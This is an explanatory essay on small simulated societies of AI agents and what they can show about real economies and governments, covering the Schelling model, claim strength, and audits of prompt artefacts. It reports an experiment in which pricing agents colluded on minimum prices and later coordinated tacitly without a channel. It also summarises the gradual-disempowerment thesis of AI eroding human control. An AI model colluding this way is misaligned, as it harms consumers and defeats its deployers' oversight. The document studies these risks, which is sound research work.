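# What Small Simulated Societies of AI Agents Can Show About AI's Effects on Real Economies and Governments

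## What is a toy agent society, and what is it supposed to tell us?

A toy agent society is a small simulated economy, town or political system whose members are computer programs. In the older kind, each member follows a few rules that a researcher wrote by hand. In the kind that has spread since 2023, each member is an AI agent, which is a language model (the sort of program behind ChatGPT) that has tools, a memory and a goal, and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers put anywhere from a handful to many thousands of these agents in a shared setting, let them trade, talk or vote, and record what happens to prices, wealth or opinion. The real economy, political system or process they want to learn about is called the simulation's target.

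Some of the interest comes from people who worry that AI could slowly reduce human influence over real institutions, through many small changes that nobody plans. They would like to watch something similar happen in a small simulation first.

### One simulated day

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) clearly shows the parts of a toy agent society. It places 100 AI agents on a map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 registered businesses and other places. Each agent has a wallet, a bank balance and a view of the 80 metres around it. It can choose among 19 actions, such as buying food, starting a shift, paying another agent, searching its own memory or inviting a neighbour to talk. Agents that own a business can also set its prices and pay its wages.

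A run is one complete pass through such a simulation. Its horizon is the simulated time it covers. Most runs of the Pokhara town lasted two weeks, four lasted twelve weeks and one lasted twenty-six. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, which here determine the agents who populate the map. Two runs with the same rules and different seeds will come out differently by luck alone, so Regmi and colleagues ran each of their main conditions with nine seeds before comparing them.

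Time in these simulations moves in steps. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a test in which six AI-run businesses trade coffee with one another, the business day runs from nine in the morning to seven in the evening. At nine, the software charges each business its running costs, hands over deliveries and finished goods, and sends each agent a summary of its position. The agent then types a command to take an action, such as listing goods for sale or accepting an offer. Each action takes thirty virtual minutes, so a business can take at most twenty actions a day. At seven, the software works out sales to consumers, writes off stale stock, and adds late fees and interest before the next day begins.

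A language model keeps no record of yesterday unless the surrounding software supplies one. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential way to supply one for a town of twenty-five agents. The software logs everything an agent experiences as a list of plain sentences. When the agent has to act, the software picks the entries that score highest on relevance, recency and importance and gives them to the model. The model also drafts plans for the day and from time to time condenses old entries into general conclusions, and the software adds both to the list. In the full cycle, an agent observes, recalls, decides and acts, and then the software updates the world.

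These verbs are a convenience. Park and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, comparing their agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour seems believable without implying real agency.

The 2023 town became famous for a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent the idea of hosting it and scripted nothing else. Over two simulated days, agents passed the invitation to one another, one asked another to come as a date, and a group turned up at the right place and time. In an ordinary video game, a designer would have had to script the behaviour of dozens of characters to get that scene.

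Social scientists were simulating societies on computers long before language models existed. In their method, called agent-based modelling, the researcher specifies many individuals and their rules, and overall patterns arise from what the individuals do. The classic statement is the 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, which studies of language-model agents such as *Artificial Institutions* (2026) still cite. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), two obstacles long held this work back. Researchers found it hard to check whether the simulated behaviour was realistic, and large populations took a great deal of computing. Hand-written rules also limited agents to behaviour that the rules' author had foreseen. Language models removed that limit, and agents built on them can converse in ordinary language, draw on broad background knowledge and take on different personalities.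 The other two obstacles remain. Realism is still hard to check, since talking more fluently does not make an agent a more accurate model of a person. The simulations also still take a great deal of computing, and the Pokhara runs alone used 21.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

### Why people worried about AI want simulations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without a malfunction, a plot or any AI system seizing control. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for human labour and judgement, competition pushes firms and states to adopt it, so they depend less on people and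 people lose leverage over them. Losses in one area then lead to losses in others, because money buys political influence and politics changes the rules of the economy. In this account, people eventually can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they cannot regain the ability to do so.

This thesis is hard to test because no large economy in history has stopped needing people. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the protection people get from being needed is hard to notice because nobody has seen it absent. Inspecting a single AI system closely wouldn't settle the matter either, because the thesis concerns structural dynamics, meaning changes that come from interactions among many actors, incentives and institutions. The drift could go on while every system does exactly what its owner asked. Developers mostly test their models one at a time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore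 include a better account of "civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics" among the research they want.

One of them, Raymond Douglas (2025), soon made the request more concrete in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work he hoped others would take up. Under the heading "Simulating entire civilizations", he pointed out that experiments with hundreds of interacting agents had become feasible. He wanted to know how ideas spread through groups of AI agents, which ideas the interaction favours, and how good such groups are at escaping a bad but stable arrangement, in which everyone would gain from a change but nobody gains by moving first. He thinks an empirical understanding of how civilisations behave is close to a precondition for things going well once AI matches people in all areas. He adds that somebody still has to work out which experiments would be useful.

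Soto (2024) makes the fullest argument for the method in *The need for multi-agent experiments*. He splits the arrival of AI into two steps. First, people introduce agents with certain properties into certain positions, and then the agents interact with each other and with everything else. He writes that AI safety research had concentrated on the first step, and that the second could change society just as much. He argues for simulating the second step rather than relying on game theory alone, because some effects appear only at scale and in messy detail that a clean mathematical model would leave out. He points to wargames, which armed forces have used for more than a century because pure theory predicts real conflicts poorly. Theorists can also use an experiment's results to decide what to study, and then try to prove something general about them.

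Soto's case fails if one AI system quickly outgrows all the rest, because there would then be no population to study. It also depends on individual agents doing roughly what their owners want, and on there being coordination problems that clever agents won't simply solve for themselves. Each of these conditions is open to dispute. On the first, Soto makes only the modest request that nobody be nearly certain one system will outgrow the rest.

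*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar recommendation. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, catalogues how groups of AI agents can go wrong by fighting, failing to coordinate, or colluding when they should compete. To find out how likely and how severe these failures are, it recommends more open-ended simulations and, just as important, studies of how well simulations match real deployments. According to the report, the basic difficulty is a trade-off between making a simulation faithful enough to predict anything and keeping it simple enough to run and analyse. Large populations of the most advanced agents cost too much, so the report suggests training smaller models to imitate the bigger ones within a narrow domain.

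The people behind these calls form a fairly small circle. Kulveit is one of the Hammond report's 44 authors, and Hammond commented on a draft of Soto's post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. But others now see the need too. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects that dealings between AI agents could outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for grant proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation offers money for simulated environments in which advanced agents interact over extended periods. The foundation also asks applicants for a principled account of when conclusions from a simulation deserve trust, which suggests that the field does not yet have one.

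### Stand-ins for people, or the thing itself

Douglas says he is interested in simulated societies both because they offer a way to study how people interact and because the interactions of AI agents will matter in their own right. These are different projects, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

In proxy use, the agents stand in for people. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, explain that this lets researchers study how opinions polarise, how markets behave or what a policy might do when experiments on real people would be slow, expensive or unethical. The Valentine's Day town is an example. Park and colleagues set out to build "believable proxies of human behavior", and they propose that the designer of a social platform could test it on simulated users. The value of such a simulation depends on whether the agents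 act as people would. Li and Tao warn that convincing behaviour doesn't prove this, because an agent can sound just like a voter or a patient while reaching its decisions quite differently.

In direct use, the agents represent only themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents played rival sellers in a pricing game. They had identical wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until no profit is left. When the agents could talk privately, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The experiment's relevance depends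 on whether the game resembles a market in which anyone would deploy such agents, not on whether human shopkeepers would have done the same.

The same result can be an error or a discovery, depending on what the simulation is for. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepali rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents in their simulated town. About two simulated weeks later, the agents still held 96.7 percent of the money. By two separate measures, they had spent only 3 to 4 percent of it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. The simulation is therefore a broken model of how a cash grant would work in the real Pokhara, and it would make a policy look far less effective than it is. But the result may be the most interesting one in the paper for readers who want to know what happens when people let AI agents handle money.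 Regmi and colleagues take both views, opening with the question of what AI agents will do in economic roles and later calling the blocked flow of money the first thing to fix if the goal is an economy that behaves like a human one.

Direct use is becoming a field of its own. The essay *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) proposes a discipline for studying the norms and organisations that emerge among AI agents without people. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) also treat such societies as something other than simulations of human ones. To qualify as a society under their criteria, the agents must pursue their own objectives, even against the interests of others, live under shared rules, and make their own decisions. They must also be numerous and connected enough for patterns to form that can't be explained by any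 single member. Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system qualifies, so it is fair to call them all toys. The Valentine's Day town fails because its agents shared cooperative goals and were too few, and by the same standard a pricing game with eight sellers is much too small.

Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into either proxy use or direct use, because it involves AI systems displacing people within a shared economy. Simulating the whole process would require proxy use, with all its problems. Some agents would have to play the workers, voters and customers, and the simulation would have to be right about whether those people notice what is happening, organise and push back. Direct use avoids those problems but covers only how AI systems deal with each other. Soto expects that to be a large part of the process, since AI agents work so much faster than people that most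 of their dealings will be among themselves. If he is right, an experiment needs only fairly sparse input from a simulated outside world. That seems plausible for trading or logistics, but much less so for an election.

Soto's main worry about both uses is that researchers can run only simple, short experiments, and the results may not hold in the complicated real world over the long run. He grants that some of the assumptions needed to apply them there may never be testable. He argues that the experiments should still become more informative as researchers scale them up, automate part of the analysis and learn from experience which results carry over. Every AI agent that enters the real economy makes that economy harder to copy, but he guesses that for now the experiments will grow faster than that difficulty.

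The guess has held up well on size. Simulations went from twenty-five agents over two days in 2023 to a hundred agents over twenty-six weeks in 2026, and Li and Tao note social-media simulations with millions of users. But toy agent societies also differ from real economies and governments in ways that adding agents will not fix. To varying degrees, they lack long stretches of time, accumulated capital, law, real stakes, and real people to deal with. A researcher could supply some of these by connecting the experiment to the outside world, for instance through internet access, but Soto warns that this becomes dangerous as the agents become more capable.

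## What kinds of claim can a simulation support?

A toy society lacks time, capital, law and real people, and how much that matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from it. For example, a small simulated economy might have AI-run firms competing with firms whose owners and workers stand in for people. If the people's share of income falls almost to zero in one run, that run shows that such a collapse can happen under the simulation's rules. But it provides almost no evidence that real economies are heading for a collapse, or that a certain tax would prevent one.

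Claims of this sort fall into five kinds, here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A collapse can happen under these rules | The collapse came from a bug, or nobody can reproduce it | One run that others can check |
| Mechanism claim | The collapse happens because firms that employ fewer people undercut the rest | The collapse still comes when the researcher blocks undercutting | Runs with the suspected cause switched on and off, and signs that the same cause operates in the real economy |
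| Prediction of direction | People's share of real income will fall as AI-run firms spread | The share holds steady or rises | Correct forecasts, in several cases, of data that did not yet exist |
| Prediction of size or timing | The share will fall by ten points within five years | The fall is much smaller or larger, or comes at another time | Correct forecasts with a stated margin of error, from a simulation fitted to real measurements |
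| Prediction of what an intervention would do | A tax on AI-run firms would halve the fall | A real tax has no such effect | Good evidence for the mechanism, and real trials or past policy changes to compare |

A claim is stronger, in this ordering, when more facts about the world must hold for it to be true. The existence proof holds whatever happens in any real economy, while a forecast of ten points in five years fails if either number is badly off. But a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of a barometer, which predicts the weather without causing it. A simulation could likewise forecast a trend correctly while getting its causes wrong. It would then be a poor guide to policy, because policies aimed at the wrong causes wouldn't change the trend.

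The evidence also gets harder to collect. A mechanism claim has to hold when prompts are reworded and rules are changed, and a forecast needs a record of earlier forecasts. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that many published "predictions" concern events that had already happened. The language model's training data may have included the outcome. Removing identifying details from the prompt doesn't reliably help, because the model may still recognize the event.

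Wu and colleagues also warn that language models tend to answer like an average person, so a simulated crowd varies less than a real one. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed measured this variety, and most of those found less of it than among people. Where variety is too low, they want researchers to claim only qualitative patterns in the group as a whole, which would rule out most forecasts of an effect's size or timing.

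### An existence proof on a checkerboard

A famous existence proof in social science concerns the segregation of black and white residents in American cities. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) used two kinds of pieces on a board to test whether such segregation must come from either deliberate public policy or a strong wish to live apart. Many people believed it must, according to Sugden (2000) in *Credible Worlds*.

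Each piece has at most eight neighbours, which are the pieces on the squares around it. It is content if at least half of them are of its own kind, so an even mix is enough. Discontented pieces take turns moving to the nearest empty square where they would be content, without anticipating what the others will do.

A four-by-four board with six Xs, six Os and four empty squares is enough to show how this works. The discontented pieces move in turn, row by row from the top left. If two suitable squares are equally near, the piece moves to the one further left.

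```
Start        After 4 moves    After 6 moves

X O X O      . O . O          . O . O
O X O .      O O O X          O O O X
X O . X      X O X X          O . X X
. X O .      X X . .          X X X .
```

Eight of the twelve pieces are discontented at the start. The X in the top left corner goes first. Only one of its three neighbours is an X, so it moves to the bottom left corner, where two of three are. The O that was beside it now has two Os among four neighbours instead of two among five, so it is content and stays where it is. Three more pieces move in this round, and by then the rest of the original eight are content without having moved.

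But these moves have left two pieces discontent that were content at the start. The X at the left of the third row began with two Xs among its four neighbours and now has two among five. The O next to it began with Os as half of its neighbours and now has fewer than half. After both pieces move, all twelve are content. Across all the pieces, 20 of 50 neighbours (40 percent) were of the same kind at the start, and 32 of 46 (70 percent) are at the end. Zhang (2004) describes the general process as feedback, in which one person's move changes conditions for others and induces them to move too.

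Schelling's board had 13 rows, 16 columns and 138 pieces, of which 43 were discontented at the start. About half of the average piece's neighbours were of its own kind. Once everyone was content, that share had risen to between four-fifths and five-sixths, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When he moved the pieces in a different order from the same start, the result was more segregated still. The pieces' demands didn't require this segregation, since a regular checkerboard pattern would have given everyone an even mix, but uncoordinated moves didn't produce that pattern.

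The amount of segregation depends more on the share of like neighbours each person demands than popular accounts suggest. When Schelling lowered the demand to about one-third, he found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When the demand was one-half or more, there were at least four. Sugden describes a later version of the game on an eight-by-eight board, with one-third as a sample threshold, and reports that his own computer runs confirmed sharp segregation even from quite weak demands. The two accounts are hard to reconcile at one-third. We can safely conclude that a wish not to be outnumbered is enough to produce sharp segregation, but milder wishes may or may not be, depending on the details of the board.

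That is still enough to refute the view that segregation *requires* policy or strong prejudice. The view is a claim about every possible case, so one counterexample defeats it. The board didn't have to resemble Chicago. Gradual Disempowerment claims that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it, and that claim can be tested in the same way. A simulation in which this happened would show that it is possible, at least under that simulation's rules.

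### Why real cities are segregated

Schelling left the causes of actual segregation open. He omitted organised discrimination, legal and illegal, and the sorting of people by income. He said he was not claiming that these mattered less than individual choice, which he allowed might rank only third in importance. The web page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America.

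*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that Schelling's board leaves out, which gives some idea of what testing the model against a city involves. Real neighbourhoods have irregular borders and more than two groups, whose preferences differ. Households also care about schools, safety, transport and cost. And the same overall level of segregation can arise from very different reasoning by individuals.

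Their test used the 2010 census of Chicago, with 781 districts and 19,235 simulated households. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is roughly the share of one group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix. For black and white residents, the real figure was 0.835. The researchers moved 15 percent of households at random, which lowered the index to about 0.72, and then let the households relocate over 15 steps.

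AI agents playing the households brought the index back up to 0.782. Schelling's simple rule, with a threshold of one-half, reached 0.788 when households chose the best available destination and 0.743 when they chose at random. Two more elaborate rules got closer to the real figure for black and white residents but, unlike the AI agents, pushed Asian and white residents too far apart. In a separate experiment on part of the city, the index fell by 0.033 when racial information was hidden from the agents and rose by 0.110 in matching runs that included it.

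Hiding the information is the right sort of test for a mechanism claim, and it shows that racial preferences drove the recovery in the simulation. It says much less about how Chicago became segregated. Every run began with most of the real pattern already in place, so the experiment tested whether household choices could restore segregation, not whether they created it. The simulation also limited movement, and when the researchers removed those limits, segregation exceeded the census figures. The only actors are households choosing where to live. Without landlords or lenders who turn people away, the simulation can't show how much discrimination matters compared with preference.

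Zhang and colleagues also ran Schelling's game on an ordinary grid with AI agents in place of the rule. When the agents saw only numbers about their neighbours, everyone was satisfied by step 12. When the prompt also mentioned moving costs and patience, the agents reached the same segregated outcome at step 18. Even in a model this simple, the added wording made the process take 50% longer without changing the outcome, so the simulation could support a claim about direction but not about timing.

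### Growing a pattern does not identify its cause

Joshua Epstein, a co-author of *Growing Artificial Societies*, gave agent-based modelling its usual standard of success, generative sufficiency, which a model meets if its rules are enough to produce the pattern the researcher wants to understand. As Zhao and colleagues put it, growing a pattern reveals a sufficient condition for it, which may not be a necessary one. A simulation that reproduces a real pattern therefore doesn't prove that its rules explain the real case, because something else may have produced the same pattern there.

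In one variant of his model, Schelling changed the pieces' motive from avoiding being outnumbered to seeking company. Each piece wanted three neighbours of its own kind and didn't care how many of the other kind lived nearby. On the resulting board, just over 75 percent of neighbours were alike and 38 percent of pieces had no neighbour of the other kind, compared with about 80 and 40 percent under the original rule. Someone who saw only the two finished boards could hardly tell which motive had produced which. Schelling concluded that overall patterns usually don't reveal individual motives.

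Such a model offers what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about rather than how it did. Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, argue that these explanations are valuable because researchers choose among a "menu of possible explanations". A model that adds an item to the menu improves their understanding even if the item turns out not to be the cause in the case at hand. After Schelling's model, researchers could no longer infer strong prejudice from a map of a divided city alone and had to look for other evidence.

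Sugden claims more for the best models. He points out that Schelling spends pages on real situations, such as where black and white players sit in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, which would be wasted effort if Schelling only wanted a logical counterexample. In Sugden's view, a model describes an imaginary world, and we can apply its conclusions to the real world only by inductive inference. We can be more confident in that inference when the imaginary world is a more credible account of what could have been true. To be credible, a model's assumptions must be consistent and must also fit "what is known about causal processes in the real world", as Sugden says in a passage that the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes.

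This standard works quite well for Schelling's model, whose single assumption about people fits in one sentence that any reader can compare with experience. It works less well for AI agents, because nobody can read the rule that determines when an agent moves house, and readers end up judging its fluent explanations instead.

Part of this difficulty disappears when AI agents represent only themselves. Anthropic's price-matching sellers are an existence proof that AI agents can keep prices aligned without a private channel. Whether they would do so in a real market is a separate question.

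### A working agent is not a validated society

Zhao and colleagues turn these distinctions into a checklist, the Mechanism Plausibility Scale. It rates how far a simulation goes towards explaining something, based on which parts the researcher has supplied. They illustrate it with an imaginary social network populated by AI agents.

- **Level 0, a simulation.** The agents post and reply, and the researcher watches what happens, with no particular phenomenon in mind.
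- **Level 1, plus a defined target.** The researcher says exactly what would count as polarisation, such as a certain clustering of opinions over time, and the simulation produces it. The cause could still be the prompts, the shape of the network or the feed that selects posts.
- **Level 2, plus a hypothesis.** The researcher proposes that agents respond to posts they agree with and that the feed then spreads those posts further. The researcher also states which part of the simulation represents which part of the real platform. Other people can now argue with the explanation.
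- **Level 3, plus evidence.** The agents' opinions come from survey data, the feed copies a documented one, and turning down its amplification reduces polarisation, in line with earlier studies.

Level 3 ranges from a single supporting fact to a very well-tested model. Zhao and colleagues add an imaginary end point, Level Ω, where no doubt remains about the mechanism. They argue that nobody can reach it, because every explanation raises further questions about its parts and a failed test doesn't show which part was wrong.

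An existence proof needs only Level 1. A claim about a mechanism needs Level 2 before anyone can test it and Level 3 before anyone should believe it. Forecasts fit this scale less well, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that predictive models may need a separate one. A low level is a problem only when a simulation's conclusions require a higher one.

They repeatedly found one version of this mistake in papers on language-model simulations. Researchers showed that their individual agents worked and treated this as support for the simulated society's results. In older agent-based models, a working agent was unremarkable, since an agent that failed to follow its rules was a bug. Language-model agents are new and complicated, so papers spend many pages showing that an agent remembers facts or converses naturally. A simulation needs agents with these abilities, but the abilities aren't evidence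 that opinions polarise in the real world for the reason they polarised in the simulation. Similarly, the success of the simulated Valentine's Day party shows that the agents could pass on an invitation and keep an appointment, but it isn't evidence about how news travels through a real town.

Researchers usually test simulations in ways that make it easy to mistake believable output for accurate prediction. Zhao and colleagues cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on "believability", meaning that people or language models judged whether the output seemed realistic. That may be adequate for brainstorming. A university's emergency planners, who spent a year helping to design simulations, doubted the predictions even when the agents behaved believably. They still found the simulations useful, because seeing a simulated evacuation that was clearly wrong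 reminded them of things they knew but hadn't written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps.

A simulation's believability does not justify using it to predict what a policy would do. A researcher who changes a rule in the simulation and reports the effect is relying on a mechanism, even if the paper doesn't mention one. A large literature does not fix this problem by itself. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. He suggested that the lessons might serve national leaders. Zhao and colleagues cite critics who count more than 16,000 articles on the game since 1960 and conclude that it has largely failed to explain real social phenomena.

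### What repeated runs add

The number of runs limits what a researcher can conclude even about the simulation itself. If the simulated economy collapses in its first run and the software has no bug, then collapse is possible under those rules, however many later runs end without one. But that run is very weak evidence of how often to expect a collapse. Even one collapse in 30 runs is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 percent.

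An economy that doesn't collapse in 30 independent runs may still be unstable. If the chance of collapse in each run is *p*, the chance of 30 runs without a collapse is (1 − *p*)³⁰. When *p* is 10 percent, that is about 4 percent, which is unlikely but possible. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent runs without the event. For 30 runs, that limit is 10 percent, and the exact figure is 9.5 percent.

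Many simulations have far fewer runs than that. Each main condition in the Pokhara town had nine runs, so an event that never occurred in them could still have a rate of up to 28 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the same simulation. Changing the seed makes the random events in each run independent. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the company behind a language model can update it without notice, so runs made a few weeks apart may come from different simulations. All the runs also share the same rules, prompts and starting conditions, so repeating them doesn't show what would happen under others. With 30,000 runs without a collapse, the upper limit on the simulated economy's chance of collapse would fall to 0.01 percent, but a real economy's chance would be as uncertain as before.

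## Did the simulated society produce the result, or did the way it was written?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI agents trust each other less as their simulated economy gets poorer, and every agent's prompt says that hard times make people suspicious. The agents will probably grow suspicious in every run, but the researcher will have precisely measured the effect of the prompt. Such a result is an artefact, meaning it comes from how the simulation was written rather than from the process under study.

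Researchers need to rule out the way a simulation was written as the cause of a result before they ask whether the result holds in the real world. If a simulated economy collapses only when the agents' instructions come as a bulleted list, the collapse is an artefact, and it hardly matters how closely the economy resembles a real one. Testing for robustness, which means checking whether a result persists after reasonable changes to the simulation, is also fairly easy because it requires more runs but no data about the world.

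### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 studies, from 350 papers, that used language-model agents to simulate group behaviour. PIMMUR stands for six principles that the auditors think a simulation should meet before anyone treats its results as evidence about human society. The pass rates below exclude studies that gave too little information to judge.

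| Principle | What it requires | A simulation that breaks it | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | Identical copies of one model, with only their names changed | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | One agent reads that ten peers chose option A, but the peers don't exist | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry past events forward | Agents in a rumour chain reword the last message and retain nothing | 83.5% |
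| Minimal Control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | The prompt tells agents to be biased, and the paper reports that they are | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | The setup closely copies a famous experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people | The researcher compares the result only with a theorist's equation | 36.1% |

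Only 14 studies (2.4 percent) met all six principles, and 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one. The first three were easy to meet. A study could meet Profile just by giving its agents different job titles.

To test Unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. A study failed if at least three of the six models recognised the experiment. None of the bargaining studies passed, and only 37 percent of the market simulations did. The pass rate was 87.5 percent for open-ended agent societies, the category closest to the simulated towns, but the audit covered only ten of them.

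Recognition matters because language models' training data includes descriptions of the classic experiments and their expected results. An agent that recognises one of these experiments may act out the textbook result. People can do something similar. The auditors cite a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

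In an earlier pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o recognised the experiment only 50.8 percent of the time. The auditors say the rate rose because more capable models are better informed and so more likely to recognise a famous study from its setup. That is plausible, and newer training data probably also includes more papers about these simulations. But the two figures come from different papers as well as different models, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to the models. Measuring that would require running both generations on the same papers.

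The evidence on Minimal Control is weaker. The same six models flagged 50.6 percent of the prompts for steering agents too much, in ways that could have decided the outcome in advance, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 percent. The models' judgments agreed only moderately with human judgments on the 33 simulations that people also assessed. The models tended to flag personality descriptions, which the human experts considered necessary for a realistic population. However, many papers don't publish their full prompts, so the auditors regard all the audit's pass rates as upper limits.

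### Five experiments run again

A study can break a principle and still reach the right conclusion, so the auditors also repeated five published experiments without the suspected faults.

In the first, which concerned fake news, two agents start with a false story and the rest hear it in conversation. The original prompt said that people often show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what they already believe, and told the agents to do the same. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from about 56 to 33 percent. A gap remained when the auditors reworded the prompts. Without the instruction, agents often asked for independent verification before accepting a claim.

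The second was a version of the telephone game, in which a message passes along a chain of 15 agents. The original study found that messages survived well, but it had told the agents to pass them on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The auditors found no statistically significant difference between this drift and that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the comparison only narrowly missed significance, so it is poor evidence that the two are the same.

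The third experiment tested balance theory, an idea from social psychology that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompts listed who liked whom and asked each agent whether its new opinion of another would be positive or negative. All six models recognised the theory, and some agents cited it by name in their reasoning. The auditors hid the labels and had the agents work out their relationships through discussion. The share of balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 percent. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

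In the fourth study, on herd behaviour, a single agent was originally told how many others had chosen each answer. When the auditors replaced this with a round-table discussion, the odds that an agent would switch its answer fell by about a third.

The fifth result, in which a few agents in a growing social network came to hold a large share of the friendships, held up when the auditors tested it. The original researchers had shown each newcomer how many friends everyone had, which could easily lead it to pick the popular ones. The auditors hid the counts and let agents choose friends by talking to them, and the resulting networks had much the same shape. The auditors used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500.

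The auditors chose five studies that broke Minimal Control or Unawareness, made claims about human behaviour and had released complete code, so four failures among them don't mean that 80 percent of published results are artefacts. The evidence is also clearer for fake news and the telephone game, where the auditors changed little more than a sentence, than for herd behaviour, where they changed the task. People would probably also follow a majority less readily if they had to infer its view from a conversation. In a further test of balance theory, adding interaction alone made almost no difference, while concealing the purpose of the experiment lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

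### The same instructions in a different layout

A prompt can change a result without hinting at the answer. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Two agents play ten rounds, each choosing to cooperate or defect. In each round, both get three points if they both cooperate and one point if they both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets five points and the other gets none.

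Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, studies its opponent for patterns to exploit, and adapts. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. In May 2026 they reported that changing the layout shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, while the same change shifted it by only about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Their October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the full results.

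| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to list | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 percent of the time when their persona was written as prose and 23 percent of the time when it was written as a list. A researcher who used only the prose version would have reported that these agents almost always cooperate.

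The three versions differ in wording as well as layout. The prose has the agent seek an advantage "while staying competitive", and the list has "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate item. But the table repeats the list's phrases almost word for word, adding labels such as "Goal" and "Style", and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated nearly as much with the table as with the prose. For that model, the layout and labels seem to matter far more than the phrasing. Gemini's agents behaved the same with the list as with the table, so the phrasing may well have been the cause for them.

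Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Changing how agents saw the record of past rounds moved it by 6 points at most.

Researchers can't rely on testing one agent at a time to find such weak spots, because interaction between agents can magnify or hide the effect of a difference between prompts, and a single-agent test won't show which to expect. In October, Ye and colleagues compared games between two agents with games against four scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates. Switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the scripts and by 75 points between agents. Switching from prose to the table changed it by 59 points against the scripts but by only 1 point between agents.

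Their other experiment simulated an echo chamber. A hundred agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds on a social network. When the starting network linked like-minded agents only slightly more often than chance, 46 percent of interactions were between agents on the same side. In two networks with more clustering, the figure was 54 percent. The claim therefore holds only for some networks, which isn't a flaw, because real networks differ in the same way.

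The researchers rewrote the agents' profiles from bullet points into prose, and the effect is harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time, but they directed more of their replies and reposts at people who disagreed with them. A measure of how strongly the network clusters by opinion, where zero means random mixing, fell by 0.19. It had been about 0.25 in the default version of the May experiments.

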